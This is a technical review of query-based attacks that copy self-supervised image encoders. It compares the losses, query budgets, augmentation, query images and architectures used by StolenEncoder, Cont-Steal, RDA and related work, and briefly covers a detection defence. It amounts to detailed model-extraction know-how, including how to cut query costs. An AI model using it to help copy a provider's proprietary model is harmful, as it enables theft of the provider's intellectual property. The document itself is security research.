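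The weaker losses are easier to tell apart. Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, trailed MSE on every task. Barlow Twins did far worse still. Its penalty on correlated entries is one likely reason, and batch size may be another. The loss is lowest when the 512 × 512 matrix of correlations between the two networks' entries has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dziedzic and colleagues used batches of 64 or 256 pictures, and a matrix computed from 256 pairs has at most 256 independent rows, so it cannot reach that form.

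The supervised contrastive loss has excellent scores in two columns, but it uses the labels of the query pictures, which here came from the test sets of those two tasks. With the SVHN target, its copy scored 11.6 points above the target on house numbers and 15.2 points below it on CIFAR-10. The copy seems to have learned to read digits more than to reproduce embeddings. This loss and Barlow Twins also used augmented pictures, unlike the other four losses.

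Access to the projection head's real output made very little difference to a copier using InfoNCE. With it, the copier reached 75.6% on CIFAR-10, 65.0% on STL-10 and 69.8% on SVHN, each within half a point of InfoNCE trained directly on the embeddings. When the copier had to rebuild the head, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 59.9%. Dziedzic and colleagues do not name the loss behind that figure, but they report that rebuilding the head helped InfoNCE and hurt MSE. Since InfoNCE scored 75.5% without a head, the 59.9% presumably comes from a loss that worked badly with the rebuilt head.

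### Embeddings against labels

When Sha and colleagues compared training on embeddings with training on labels, they gave a new final layer only to the copies trained on embeddings. Dziedzic and colleagues removed this difference. They put a CIFAR-10 classifier on top of the encoder and trained a copy on the classifier's labels. They then replaced the copy's final layer and trained the new layer on correctly labelled pictures from the downstream task.

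The copy trained on embeddings scored 75.5% on CIFAR-10. The copy trained on labels scored 65.6% without the new layer and 66.9% with it, so the extra labels closed only 1.3 points of the 9.9-point gap. They closed 3.6 of 12.2 points on STL-10 and 6.0 of 37.5 on SVHN. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the embeddings, at least for this target. The gap is widest on SVHN, where the task of reading house numbers is least like the classifier's own.

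Confidence scores carry more information than labels, but a copy trained on them was also less accurate than one trained on embeddings. When Sha and colleagues used STL-10 pictures as queries, a copy trained on a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence scores reached 35.9% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for one trained on embeddings with MSE. This comparison has the same weakness as their comparison with labels.

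### Cosine distance in a regression and in a contrastive loss

Liu and colleagues varied only the distance d in StolenEncoder's objective. They queried a CIFAR-10 target with 2,500 ImageNet pictures and scored the copies on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, using a classifier with two hidden layers. The target scored 80.67%. Copies trained with Euclidean distance scored 79.43%, those trained with ℓ1 distance (the sum of absolute differences between entries) scored 74.52%, and those trained with cosine distance scored 61.07%. With two other targets, cosine distance was again at least 15 points behind Euclidean distance, while ℓ1 was less than two points behind. They suggest that ℓ1 distance did worse than Euclidean distance because it tends to make some entries match exactly while leaving large errors in others.

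Liu and colleagues attribute the cosine result to lost information about length. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Cont-Steal's loss also ignores length but produces good copies. The results may differ because the two losses treat the direction that all embeddings share differently. A standard ResNet sets negative values to zero just before its final averaging step, so its embeddings have no negative entries and can all point in broadly similar directions.

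Suppose any two of the target's embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9. A copy that outputs their average direction for every image has a similarity of about 0.95 to each of them, so its cosine distance is only about 0.05 even though it can't distinguish between images. InfoNCE penalizes this copy much more. With 127 negatives and a temperature of 0.07, its loss is 4.85, compared with 3.45 for an exact copy. A contrastive loss depends on how much more similar the match is than the negatives, so the shared direction cancels out, and dividing by a low temperature magnifies the remaining differences.

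Cosine distance's small gradient may have added to the problem. If the copy in this example has embeddings of length 5, the gradient of cosine distance has length 0.06, whereas the gradient of Euclidean distance always has length 1. StolenEncoder's published algorithm multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate, and Liu and colleagues used the same rate for all three distances. If the experiments followed that algorithm exactly, the cosine copy's steps were about a sixteenth the size of the Euclidean copy's, and it may just have needed longer training or a higher learning rate.

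An experiment by Wu and colleagues supports the idea that cosine distance can work as a plain regression loss. They kept fixed the target (SimCLR on CIFAR-10), the 2,500 query images and the stored prototypes, varied the loss, and measured linear-probe accuracy on seven tasks. The last column of the table is a recalculation without GTSRB.

| Loss | GTSRB | SVHN | Average of seven tasks | Average without GTSRB |
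|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 32.8 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 65.7 |
| InfoNCE | 58.8 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| KL divergence | 57.0 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 72.8 |
| Cosine similarity | 55.5 | 75.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| RDA, discriminating loss only | 65.8 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| RDA, aligning loss only | 56.0 | 76.7 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| RDA, both | 62.8 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 75.0 |

Here cosine similarity beats MSE by 11.5 points, whereas Liu and colleagues found that Euclidean distance beat cosine distance. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Wu and colleagues used squared distance, prototypes in place of single embeddings, and a linear probe. They also trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so uniformly small gradients hardly slow training. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences. Together the results show only that cosine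 distance is not always a bad regression loss.

The full RDA objective scores less than a point higher on average than plain cosine similarity, and without the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, cosine similarity is slightly ahead. The paper gives two accuracies for the full method on CIFAR-10 with ten patches per picture, 79.39% in this experiment and 78.50% in another, so a one-point difference on a single task is well within what a rerun might produce.

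Of the two parts of RDA's loss, the discriminating loss does better on traffic signs (GTSRB) and the aligning loss does better on house numbers (SVHN). Wu and colleagues suspect that the aligning loss overfits the copier's query images, which would help on SVHN because it resembles those images and hurt on GTSRB because it does not. They report no measurement of the resemblance, and house numbers are not an obvious match for the queries, which were photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

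### Distillation through a softmax

Knowledge distillation trains one classifier to reproduce another's class probabilities, so it seems a natural way to copy a network. To apply it to an encoder, the copier treats each of the 512 entries of an embedding as the score for an imaginary class. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. The loss then compares the copy's probabilities with the target's.

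Two groups tried this and got very poor results. Liu and colleagues report 9.54% accuracy on traffic signs, compared with 79.43% for StolenEncoder. Sha and colleagues used KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and gives the copy the same gradient as cross-entropy. Their copies agreed with a CIFAR-10 target on 21.3% of test images when the queries were CIFAR-10 images and 17.8% when they were STL-10 images. The MSE baseline reached 78.5% and 49.9%, respectively.

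Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to cross-entropy having been designed for classifiers, but this doesn't explain what exactly goes wrong. The softmax discards very little, since its probabilities determine the whole embedding except for a constant added to every entry. A copy with a perfect score would therefore be nearly exact, so the problem more likely lies in training the copy to reach that score.

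In an invented example, the target's embedding has 511 entries of 0.5 and one of 1.5, while the copy outputs 0.5 everywhere. The softmax gives the unusual entry a probability of 0.0053 in the target and 0.0020 in the copy. The gradient of the loss with respect to the copy's embedding is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, so its length is about 0.003. With Euclidean distance as the loss, the length would be 1, about 300 times as large. When an embedding has one entry far above the rest, that entry takes nearly all the probability, and errors in the others hardly affect the softmax-based loss.

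This account fits the better result for KL divergence in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, where it averaged 70.6% and beat both MSE and InfoNCE. The account fits because Adam would make up for a gradient that is small throughout training. This is only suggestive, since Sha and colleagues do not specify their optimizer for these runs and Wu and colleagues also changed the stored answers. The result from Wu and colleagues is still enough to rule out the claim that a softmax loss cannot copy an encoder.

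### What contrast adds to regression

Sha and colleagues compared Cont-Steal with earlier methods for copying a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, and scored the copies on CIFAR-10. When the images used for copying also came from CIFAR-10, agreement was 0.785 for the MSE baseline, 0.811 for StolenEncoder, 0.826 for InfoNCE and 0.845 for Cont-Steal. With STL-10 images, the figures were 0.499, 0.766, 0.806 and 0.829, in the same order.

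The order is the same in both cases. With STL-10 pictures, Cont-Steal scores 0.330 above the baseline and StolenEncoder scores 0.267 above it. StolenEncoder still uses regression and differs from the baseline mainly in using augmented pictures, so most of the improvement does not require a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss may explain the remaining 0.063, but the comparison is uneven because Cont-Steal sends the target a new view of every picture in every epoch, while StolenEncoder sends each picture once.

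Cont-Steal's lead over InfoNCE is smaller, 0.019 with CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.023 with STL-10 pictures. Other experiments in the paper give a rough idea of how much such figures can vary. For a SimCLR target trained on CIFAR-10 and queries from STL-10, Sha and colleagues report agreement of 0.812, 0.829 and 0.832 in three different places. All three are above the 0.806 for InfoNCE, the lowest by only 0.006.

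Batch size had a larger effect than the choice between these two losses. Agreement was 0.827 with batches of 16 and 0.775 with batches of 256. This fits poorly with Cont-Steal's premise that more negatives help, since a batch of 16 supplies 30 negatives for each picture and a batch of 256 supplies 510. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of negatives, because smaller batches also mean more updates per epoch at the same learning rate.

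A direct test of the copy's own negatives would settle the question, but the paper contradicts itself about what its test removed. The supplement's text describes removing the negatives that come from the copy, for a target trained on CIFAR-10 with BYOL, a self-supervised method that needs no negatives. It reports that agreement with STL-10 pictures fell from 0.817 to 0.314. The table has the same two numbers, but its labels refer to removing the comparisons with the target's embeddings, and its caption lists STL-10 as the target's training data.

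The table's label fits the numbers better. Without the copy's own negatives, Cont-Steal's loss becomes InfoNCE, which scored 0.806 in the paper's other comparison. That comparison used a SimCLR encoder as the target, but a fall to 0.314 would still be surprising. Removing the target's embeddings from the denominator changes the loss more, because the loss then no longer separates a picture's match from the target's embeddings of other pictures.

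The conference version by Sha and colleagues does not resolve this. Its main text says that the copy's own negatives improve performance and cites the same table number, but does not include the table. If the label is right, the only evidence for these extra negatives is the narrow lead over InfoNCE, and the large drop instead shows how much the contrastive loss depends on the target's embeddings of other pictures.

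### Reruns by other groups

Wu and colleagues reran the earlier methods against their own CIFAR-10 target, using the same 2,500 pictures for each. Averaged over seven tasks, the accuracy ratio was 0.640 for the MSE baseline, 0.821 for StolenEncoder and 0.885 for Cont-Steal. Sha and colleagues had found the same order, but Wu and colleagues developed neither Cont-Steal nor StolenEncoder. The traffic-sign task, GTSRB, again had a large influence on the averages, with a ratio of 0.956 for Cont-Steal and 0.637 for StolenEncoder. StolenEncoder was slightly ahead on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing).

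The same rerun conflicts with StolenEncoder's original results. Liu and colleagues reported a ratio of 0.98 on GTSRB, also for a CIFAR-10 target and 2,500 pictures. They trained a larger copy, a ResNet-34 instead of a ResNet-18, and their downstream classifier had two hidden layers, which can use information that a linear probe cannot. Either difference could explain part of the gap, as could the choice of pictures or a less careful implementation in the rerun.

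*BESA* also runs three existing attacks, but its headline result, an improvement of up to 24.63%, measures the benefit of recovering clean embeddings from perturbed ones and does not rank the losses. Dziedzic and colleagues' tests of noise as a defence include runs without noise, which provide a more useful comparison on unaltered embeddings. With 9,000 queries, an MSE copy scored 66.3% on CIFAR-10, while InfoNCE copies trained with two augmented views per picture scored 53.1% and 52.2%. In the main comparison, the two losses had tied at 75.5%. The augmented views are another difference between the runs, so the result does not show that MSE is better, but it does show that training details can easily change how the losses compare.

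In its own paper's comparison, RDA averaged an accuracy ratio of 0.898 with a hundredth of Cont-Steal's queries. Wu and colleagues report a lead of 1.22% over Cont-Steal, meaning percentage points of that ratio. RDA won on five of the seven tasks, and the differences ranged from 3.6 points in its favour to 1.3 against, so the average lead is small compared with the variation between tasks.

RDA's lead over StolenEncoder is more informative about the loss. In this run, both methods queried each picture once, unaltered, so they had the same stored embeddings. The gain from 0.821 to 0.898 must therefore come from the training loss or from the augmented patches that RDA gives the copy, not from averaging several views into a prototype. RDA still led on CIFAR-10 when Wu and colleagues trained the earlier methods for 300 epochs instead of 100 to allow for RDA's slower training.

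## How augmentation and stored answers change the query budget

Cont-Steal makes a hundred times as many queries as RDA because it sends new augmented views of its pictures in every epoch, while RDA sends each picture once and reuses the stored embedding. Querying an altered version of an old picture costs as much as querying a new picture, so the choice between sending new views and reusing stored embeddings can affect the copier's bill far more than the number of pictures does.

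### Counting the queries

The table gives each method's query budget for a surrogate dataset of N pictures and e epochs of training, with N = 2,500 and e = 100 as an example.

| Method | What the copier sends | Queries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE baseline, StolenEncoder | each picture once | N | 2,500 |
| RDA with n views per picture | n views of each picture, before training | nN | 25,000 (n = 10) |
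| Cont-Steal | a new view of each picture in every epoch | eN | 250,000 |
| StolenEncoder with fresh answers | each picture once, plus a new view in every epoch | (e + 1)N | 252,500 |

The bottom row shows the number of queries that Liu and colleagues calculate for their ideal objective, before they replace fresh answers with stored ones. The extra N queries are for the unaltered images.

The factor of e assumes that every epoch produces views the copier has not sent before. This is realistic for crops and colour shifts, which can produce practically unlimited views. A horizontal flip produces only one new view per image, so a copier who used only flips could query each image and its mirror image once, store the answers, and make 2N queries in total.

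### Stored answers against fresh ones

Liu and colleagues tested whether the fresh answers are worth the extra queries. They copied a SimCLR encoder that had been trained on CIFAR-10, training the copy on ImageNet images for 100 epochs, and measured accuracy on the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset. The target encoder scored 80.67%.

| Method | Queries, 1,500 pictures | Accuracy | Queries, 2,500 pictures | Accuracy |
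|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on the copier's own pictures | 0 | 66.42% | 0 | 71.40% |
| Copying without augmentation | 1,500 | 44.47% | 2,500 | 51.50% |
| Copying with fresh answers | 151,500 | 76.71% | 252,500 | 79.11% |
| StolenEncoder, with stored answers | 1,500 | 77.73% | 2,500 | 79.17% |

Stored answers scored 1.02 points higher than fresh ones with 1,500 pictures and 0.06 points higher with 2,500. Neither lead means much, since the same paper elsewhere reports a different score for StolenEncoder, 79.43%, with the same 2,500-picture settings. Fresh answers required 150,000 extra queries with 1,500 pictures and 250,000 with 2,500, and brought no measurable benefit in either case.

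Reusing stored embeddings suits this target because SimCLR had trained it to produce similar embeddings for an image under all of StolenEncoder's default augmentations. The stored embeddings should therefore have been close to the fresh ones. Liu and colleagues report the comparison only for this encoder. Fresh embeddings could still help when copying CLIP or MAE, whose training gives less reason to expect such invariance.

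Augmentation made a large difference. Without it, the copy was about 20 points worse than a SimCLR encoder that the copier could have trained on the same pictures without queries. Their training was unequal, though, because the SimCLR encoder used the target's settings, including 1,000 epochs, while the copy had 100. With augmentation, the copy was better than the SimCLR encoder, but its advantage shrank from 11.3 points when the copier had 1,500 pictures to 7.8 points with 2,500.

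The exact choice of augmentation mattered less. Liu and colleagues tried all 15 combinations of crops, flips, colour changes and greyscale with 2,500 pictures, and accuracy ranged from 71.47% to 79.94%. Flips alone gave 76.86%, which is surprising because flipping adds only one new version of each picture.

Smaller training steps may explain part of the 28-point drop in accuracy with 2,500 pictures. Liu and colleagues removed augmentation by setting the weight λ to zero, which removes 20/21 of the total weight in the loss. With the fixed learning rate in their published algorithm, the copy without augmentation would have taken steps about 21 times smaller. In a separate test, cutting StolenEncoder's learning rate by a factor of ten lowered accuracy from 79.43% to 72.22%, so smaller steps probably don't explain most of the 28-point drop.

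Storing answers also allows longer training without more queries. With the same 2,500 queries, StolenEncoder reached 51.11% after 10 epochs, 79.43% after 100 and 81.74% after 200. Going from 100 to 200 epochs would have raised the budget from 252,500 queries to 502,500 if it had needed fresh answers in each epoch.

### Cont-Steal's bill

Sha and colleagues estimate that copying an encoder with Cont-Steal costs much less than training one. They put the cost of training the SimCLR target at $58.68 and 20.01 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and the cost of copying it at $11.83 and 0.62 hours. The $11.83 is $1.83 for computing plus $10 for 10,000 queries, at an assumed price of $1 per 1,000 queries based on Amazon's cloud service.

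That number is hard to reconcile with an algorithm that sends new views in every epoch. Over 100 epochs, 10,000 queries would cover only 100 pictures, fewer than the 128 in a single batch. If 10,000 is instead the number of pictures, 100 epochs would take a million queries and cost $1,000, about 17 times the price of training the target from scratch. Using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures would cost $5,000.

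The training time also makes it unlikely that the copier used only 10,000 views, since processing them in 0.62 hours would mean a rate of 4.5 views per second. When Wu and colleagues reran Cont-Steal, it processed 2,500 pictures for 100 epochs in 4.08 minutes, or about 1,000 views per second. The hardware and picture sizes may have differed, but that would hardly explain a rate more than 200 times lower. The $10 therefore probably pays for one query per picture.

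Such a budget would be correct if the copier stored one answer for each picture and reused it. The published algorithm does not do this, and Wu and colleagues count Cont-Steal's queries as the number of pictures times the number of epochs. The cost analysis by Sha and colleagues gives neither number, so it does not show that the attack as published is cheaper than training. At their prices, the copy stops being cheaper at 56,850 queries, enough for 568 pictures over 100 epochs.

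The comparison is unusually demanding because the target is small and cheap to train. If the target had cost a million dollars to train, a $1,000 query bill would be negligible. Query prices also vary, and Clarifai charged about three times what Sha and colleagues assume.

In another experiment in the same paper, Sha and colleagues varied the share of STL-10 images used and the number of epochs, again for a SimCLR target trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows four of the results, which can be used to compare the attacks by number of queries. The query counts are recalculated, with N as the size of the full surrogate dataset and assuming that Cont-Steal sends fresh views.

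| Attack | Share of pictures | Epochs | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE baseline | 100% | 100 | N | 0.479 |
| Cont-Steal | 10% | 10 | N | 0.562 |
| Cont-Steal | 10% | 50 | 5N | 0.675 |
| Cont-Steal | 100% | 100 | 100N | 0.812 |

Sending a tenth of the pictures ten times uses as many queries as sending them all once. Cont-Steal therefore used the same number of queries as the baseline, and it beat the baseline by 0.083 with only a hundredth of the training steps.

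StolenEncoder, which also sends each picture once, is a stronger competitor. It reached agreement of 0.766 in Sha and colleagues' comparison of losses on STL-10 pictures. If that run used the full dataset, StolenEncoder was about 0.2 ahead of Cont-Steal at N queries and still ahead at 5N. Cont-Steal might have done better if it had divided its N queries differently, since ten epochs on a tenth of the pictures is very little training.

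### Paying for a few views in advance

RDA falls between these two extremes, because the copier queries the encoder with the views used to build each prototype before training starts and sends no more queries after that.

Wu and colleagues say RDA needs less than 10% of Cont-Steal's queries, but in their main comparison it needs exactly 10%, or 25,000 against 250,000. The claim holds for longer training. In their 300-epoch test, Cont-Steal would need 750,000 queries, and RDA's 25,000 would be 3.3% of that. In their conference abstract, they also claim "exponentially fewer queries", but the saving is a factor of e/n, which grows only linearly with the number of epochs.

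Using ten times as many queries raised RDA's average accuracy ratio over seven tasks from 0.898 to 0.937. The gain was 7.3 percentage points on GTSRB and 0.4 on MNIST. The gain cannot be attributed to averaging alone, because the run with fewer queries stored embeddings of unaltered images, while the larger run used augmented patches.

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of views from 1 to 100 and found little improvement beyond ten. They attribute the plateau to the small surrogate dataset, but averaging would produce a plateau even with a larger one. With ten views, a prototype's expected squared distance from the target's embedding of a new view is within 10% of the lowest possible value, and a hundred views would only bring it within 1%. Going from ten views to a hundred would require 225,000 more queries for 2,500 pictures.

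A copier with a fixed budget must also choose between more views of each picture and more pictures. Wu and colleagues tested this tradeoff with the CIFAR-10 target and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Total queries | Method | Pictures × queries per picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | RDA | 500 × 5 | 65.38% |
| 2,500 | RDA | 625 × 4 | 67.07% |
| 2,500 | RDA | 1,250 × 2 | 71.44% |
| 2,500 | RDA | 2,500 × 1 | 76.36% |
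| 2,500 | StolenEncoder | 2,500 × 1 | 71.98% |
| 25,000 | RDA | 2,500 × 10 | 78.50% |
| 25,000 | StolenEncoder | 25,000 × 1 | 76.23% |

With 2,500 queries, RDA did better each time the copier used more pictures and fewer views of each. Some of this gain may come from longer training, because a larger dataset means more updates at a fixed number of epochs. The table leaves out the most useful comparison, which is RDA with 25,000 pictures and one query for each. If the pattern at 2,500 queries continued, that setup would beat 2,500 pictures with ten queries each. Prototypes would then be worth the extra queries mainly to a copier who had run out of suitable pictures, and unlabelled photographs are usually easy to find.

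RDA shifts some of the cost from queries to computing, because by default the copy processes five patches of every picture in each epoch. Training took 10.65 minutes with RDA, compared with 4.08 for Cont-Steal. At the processor price that Sha and colleagues used, the extra time would cost about 32 cents, while the 225,000 queries RDA saves would cost $225.

Sending several views of a picture also makes a copier easier to detect. Dziedzic and colleagues tested a defence in which the provider stores the embeddings it has returned and answers with noise when a new one is too similar to one of them. Against a copier who sent two views of each picture, the defence lowered the copy's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 53.1% to 41.2%, while a legitimate customer's accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 65.4%. The detector was unreliable, however. At one threshold it missed 21.3% of the similar pairs and wrongly flagged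 15.5% of the others. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such a check could affect RDA, but a method that sends each picture only once produces far fewer similar embeddings to detect.

### How accuracy grows with the number of queries

Dziedzic and colleagues report the most detailed figures on query budgets, from copying a CIFAR-10 encoder with 500 to 50,000 SVHN images. The table gives the copies' accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the target scored 79.0%.

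| Queries | Soft nearest neighbour | MSE | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.3% | 36.1% | 35.7% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 43.4% | 38.6% |
| 5,000 | 55.5% | 55.6% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 60.4% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| 20,000 | 67.2% | 58.1% | 69.3% |
| 30,000 | 70.8% | 60.6% | 69.9% |
| 50,000 | 70.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

MSE was 4.8 points ahead of InfoNCE at 1,000 queries, level with it at 10,000 and 10.2 points behind at 50,000. MSE gained almost nothing from the last 40,000 queries. Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that MSE tends to be better for small budgets and InfoNCE for large ones. The soft nearest neighbour loss was never more than 3.4 points behind the best of the three, so it would be the safest choice in this experiment for a copier who did not know how many queries they could make.

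The crossover may depend on whether the copier augments each picture. These losses were used without augmentation, and Dziedzic and colleagues suspect that this explains the poor results with few queries. Results from StolenEncoder support that explanation, since augmentation raised accuracy on traffic signs by about 28 points without extra queries. Wu and colleagues compared losses using augmentation and prototypes, and InfoNCE reached 74.0% on CIFAR-10 with only 2,500 pictures, compared with 65.7% for MSE. MSE's advantage with small datasets may therefore be limited to training without augmentation.

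More queries did not always raise accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, the InfoNCE copy's accuracy rose from 26.4% at 500 queries to 73.1% at 10,000, then fell to 67.1% at 50,000. The target scored 65.1%, so the copy may have lost accuracy because it was becoming more like the target.

Accuracy can level off after fewer queries when the query pictures resemble the target's training data. In another experiment, Dziedzic and colleagues queried with CIFAR-10 training pictures and used the soft nearest neighbour loss. The copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 47.7% with 500 queries to 67.5% with 20,000, slightly above the 67.3% they report for the target in that experiment. With 30,000 to 50,000 queries it stayed between 65.5% and 66.6%.

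For a larger target trained on ImageNet, the copies' accuracy had not levelled off even after 250,000 queries. InfoNCE copies queried with ImageNet training pictures scored 65.2% on CIFAR-10 after 50,000 queries, 68.1% after 100,000, 79.0% after 200,000 and 80.0% after 250,000, while the target scored 90.3%. On CIFAR-100, the copy with the largest budget scored 57.0% and the target 71.5%. That budget covers about a fifth of the pictures in the target's training set. Dziedzic and colleagues note that these copies did not need augmentation either, so the same number of pictures might have produced more accurate copies with StolenEncoder's stored answers.

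## Experiments on the copier's images, architecture and starting weights

A copier with a fixed number of queries must still choose which images to send, which architecture to train and which weights to start from. Researchers have tested the first two choices on image encoders, but the most useful experiments on starting weights involve copying classifiers.

### The copier's pictures

Liu and colleagues compared three sources of pictures for copying SimCLR encoders: the target's training set, the test set from the same dataset, and ImageNet. The copier always had 5% as many pictures as the target's training set. The table gives accuracy on the GTSRB traffic signs.

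| Target trained on | Target | Copy, using the target's training pictures | Copy, using unseen pictures from the same collection | Copy, using ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.67% | 78.81% | 78.84% | 79.43% |
| Food-101 (photographs of dishes) | 79.69% | 78.20% | 77.95% | 78.12% |

For a target trained on STL-10, ImageNet pictures gave 74.57% and unseen STL-10 pictures gave 73.81%. These differences are all under one point, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a copier does not need to know what kind of pictures the target was trained on.

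Sha and colleagues found much larger differences when they copied a BYOL encoder with Cont-Steal.

| Copier's pictures | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.844 | 0.843 |
| STL-10 | 0.817 | 0.811 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.655 | 0.650 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.647 | 0.641 |

The target was trained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10 (the paper gives both), both of which contain photographs of animals and vehicles. Switching the copier's images from one to the other changed agreement by only 0.027, whereas using house numbers (SVHN) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST) lowered it by almost 0.2. A shortage of images is unlikely to explain the drop, because these two datasets have larger training sets than CIFAR-10. Sha and colleagues say that Cont-Steal performs well whatever the distribution of the copier's images, but these results support that only for images fairly similar to the target's.

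### What counts as a different distribution

The two papers do not really conflict, because they apply "different distribution" to very different degrees of mismatch. ImageNet is a broad collection of photographs that includes many animals and vehicles, so it covers much of what CIFAR-10 shows. The label hardly applies to the STL-10 target, since STL-10's images come from ImageNet. Food-101 is the hardest of the three tests, because most ImageNet photographs do not show food. In all three, the mismatch is much smaller than when an encoder for animals and vehicles is queried only with pictures of house numbers. *BESA* draws the line differently, counting CIFAR-100 as in-distribution for a CIFAR-10 encoder and SVHN as out-of-distribution.

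A narrow set of pictures can leave part of the target's behavior unknown. Fashion-MNIST pictures are grey, for example, so a copier who sends only these learns nothing about how the target treats colour. The first layer of a network for colour pictures multiplies each pixel's red, green and blue values by three weights and adds the results. A grey pixel has the same value in all three channels, so only the sum of the weights matters, and weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give the same output as weights of (0, 0, 1). On a pure red pixel, the first set gives half the red value and the second gives zero. The lack of colour cannot fully explain the drop in agreement, because SVHN is in colour and did almost as badly.

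The papers also use different test tasks. In the BYOL experiment by Sha and colleagues, the target's training data and the test task both consist of photographs of animals and vehicles, so house numbers are far from both. A low score could come from their distance from the training data or from the test task. Liu and colleagues avoid this overlap by testing on traffic signs, which do not closely resemble any of their query pictures. But their result does not show that a copy of a Food-101 encoder made with ImageNet pictures would recognise food as well as the original.

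Earlier results from Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that a copy does better on a test task when the query images are closer to that task. With similar numbers of queries, their InfoNCE copy of a CIFAR-10 encoder did better on CIFAR-10 when the queries came from CIFAR-10, and better on SVHN when they came from SVHN. Liu and colleagues suspect a similar effect in one of their experiments, where the copy of a CIFAR-10 encoder scored 77.04% on SVHN and the target scored only 59.63%. They suggest that ImageNet resembles SVHN's house numbers more than CIFAR-10 does, although the copy was also a larger network.

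The choice of images also matters more for some training methods than for others. In Sha and colleagues' comparison of losses, replacing CIFAR-10 images with STL-10 images lowered agreement by 0.286 for the MSE baseline, 0.045 for StolenEncoder, 0.020 for InfoNCE and 0.016 for Cont-Steal. Augmentation seems to make up for much of the mismatch, and a contrastive loss may too.

In *SSLGuard* (2022), a paper on watermarking encoders, Cong, He and Zhang also found that copying worked better with images from the target's own distribution. According to Liu and colleagues, that attack is equivalent to StolenEncoder without augmentation and uses cosine similarity. The finding is not fully independent of the Cont-Steal results, because He and Zhang co-wrote both papers.

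### Architecture

Sha and colleagues copied ResNet-18 encoders into five kinds of network, using CIFAR-10 for the target's training, the queries and the test task. They repeated this for targets trained with each of four self-supervised methods.

| Copy's network | Accuracy, SimCLR target | Agreement, SimCLR | Agreement, MoCo | Agreement, BYOL | Agreement, SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.839 | 0.835 | 0.857 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
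| ResNet-34 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.858 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.791 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.839 | 0.812 |

Within the ResNet family, agreement rises with depth for all four targets. The total gain is at most 0.012, but chance alone would produce this order for every target only once in 1,296 times. *SSLGuard* likewise reports that deeper copies generally do better. But depth alone is not enough, since DenseNet161 is much deeper than ResNet-18 and never beats it here. Sha and colleagues suggest that DenseNet161 and MobileNetV2 do worse because their architectures differ more from the target's.

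The largest drop in agreement from a mismatch is 0.065, for DenseNet161 and the SimSiam target. That is about a third of the drop that distant pictures caused. But the copier had the target's own training pictures every time, so the runs do not show whether a mismatch lowers agreement more when the pictures are also unfamiliar.

Liu and colleagues did the reverse experiment, keeping the copy as a ResNet-34 and changing the target's network. The table gives accuracy on traffic signs for targets trained on CIFAR-10 and copied with ImageNet pictures.

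| Target's network | Target | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.67% | 79.43% |
| ResNet-34 | 76.58% | 76.76% |
| DenseNet121 | 59.78% | 61.69% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 45.60% | 49.79% |
| VGG19 with batch normalisation | 42.68% | 48.52% |
| MobileNetV2 | 38.75% | 47.26% |
| VGG19 | 26.88% | 41.69% |

The matching architecture had no clear advantage. Across targets trained on CIFAR-10, Food-101 and STL-10, the accuracy ratio was between 0.98 and 1.00 for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

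The results for the other five targets are harder to interpret, because changing the network also changed how good the target was. Their copies all beat the originals, but that doesn't show the copying was faithful. On at least 14.8% of the test pictures, the copy of VGG19 was right and its target was wrong, so the two could agree on at most 85.2%. The copies still took on much of their targets' weakness. All five scored below the 71.40% that Liu and colleagues reached by training SimCLR on the copier's pictures without any queries, so copying a poor encoder was worse than not copying one.

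The target's architecture also made little difference in a study of copied classifiers. In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50 copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers that had four different architectures. Agreement between copy and target was 79.79% when the target was also a ResNet-50, and ranged from 78.52% to 79.51% for the other three architectures.

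### Starting weights

StolenEncoder starts the copy from random weights, while *BESA*'s algorithm allows either random or pre-trained weights. Many good encoders are free to download, and starting from one could plausibly save queries because it already produces useful embeddings.

In the ideal case, each entry of the target's embedding would be a fixed weighted sum of the public encoder's D outputs plus an offset, which gives D + 1 unknowns per entry. Each query supplies one equation for every entry, so D + 1 well-chosen queries would determine all the weights and offsets. For a public encoder with 2,048 outputs, that is 2,049 queries. Real encoders are not exact linear functions of one another, so this figure is not an estimate of how many queries copying a real encoder would take.

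There is little direct evidence on how starting from public weights affects the copying of image encoders. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Sha and colleagues compare random starting weights with public ones, so their experiments don't measure how many queries public weights save or how much accuracy they add. Two studies of classifiers come closer to this comparison, but neither isolates the effect of public weights.

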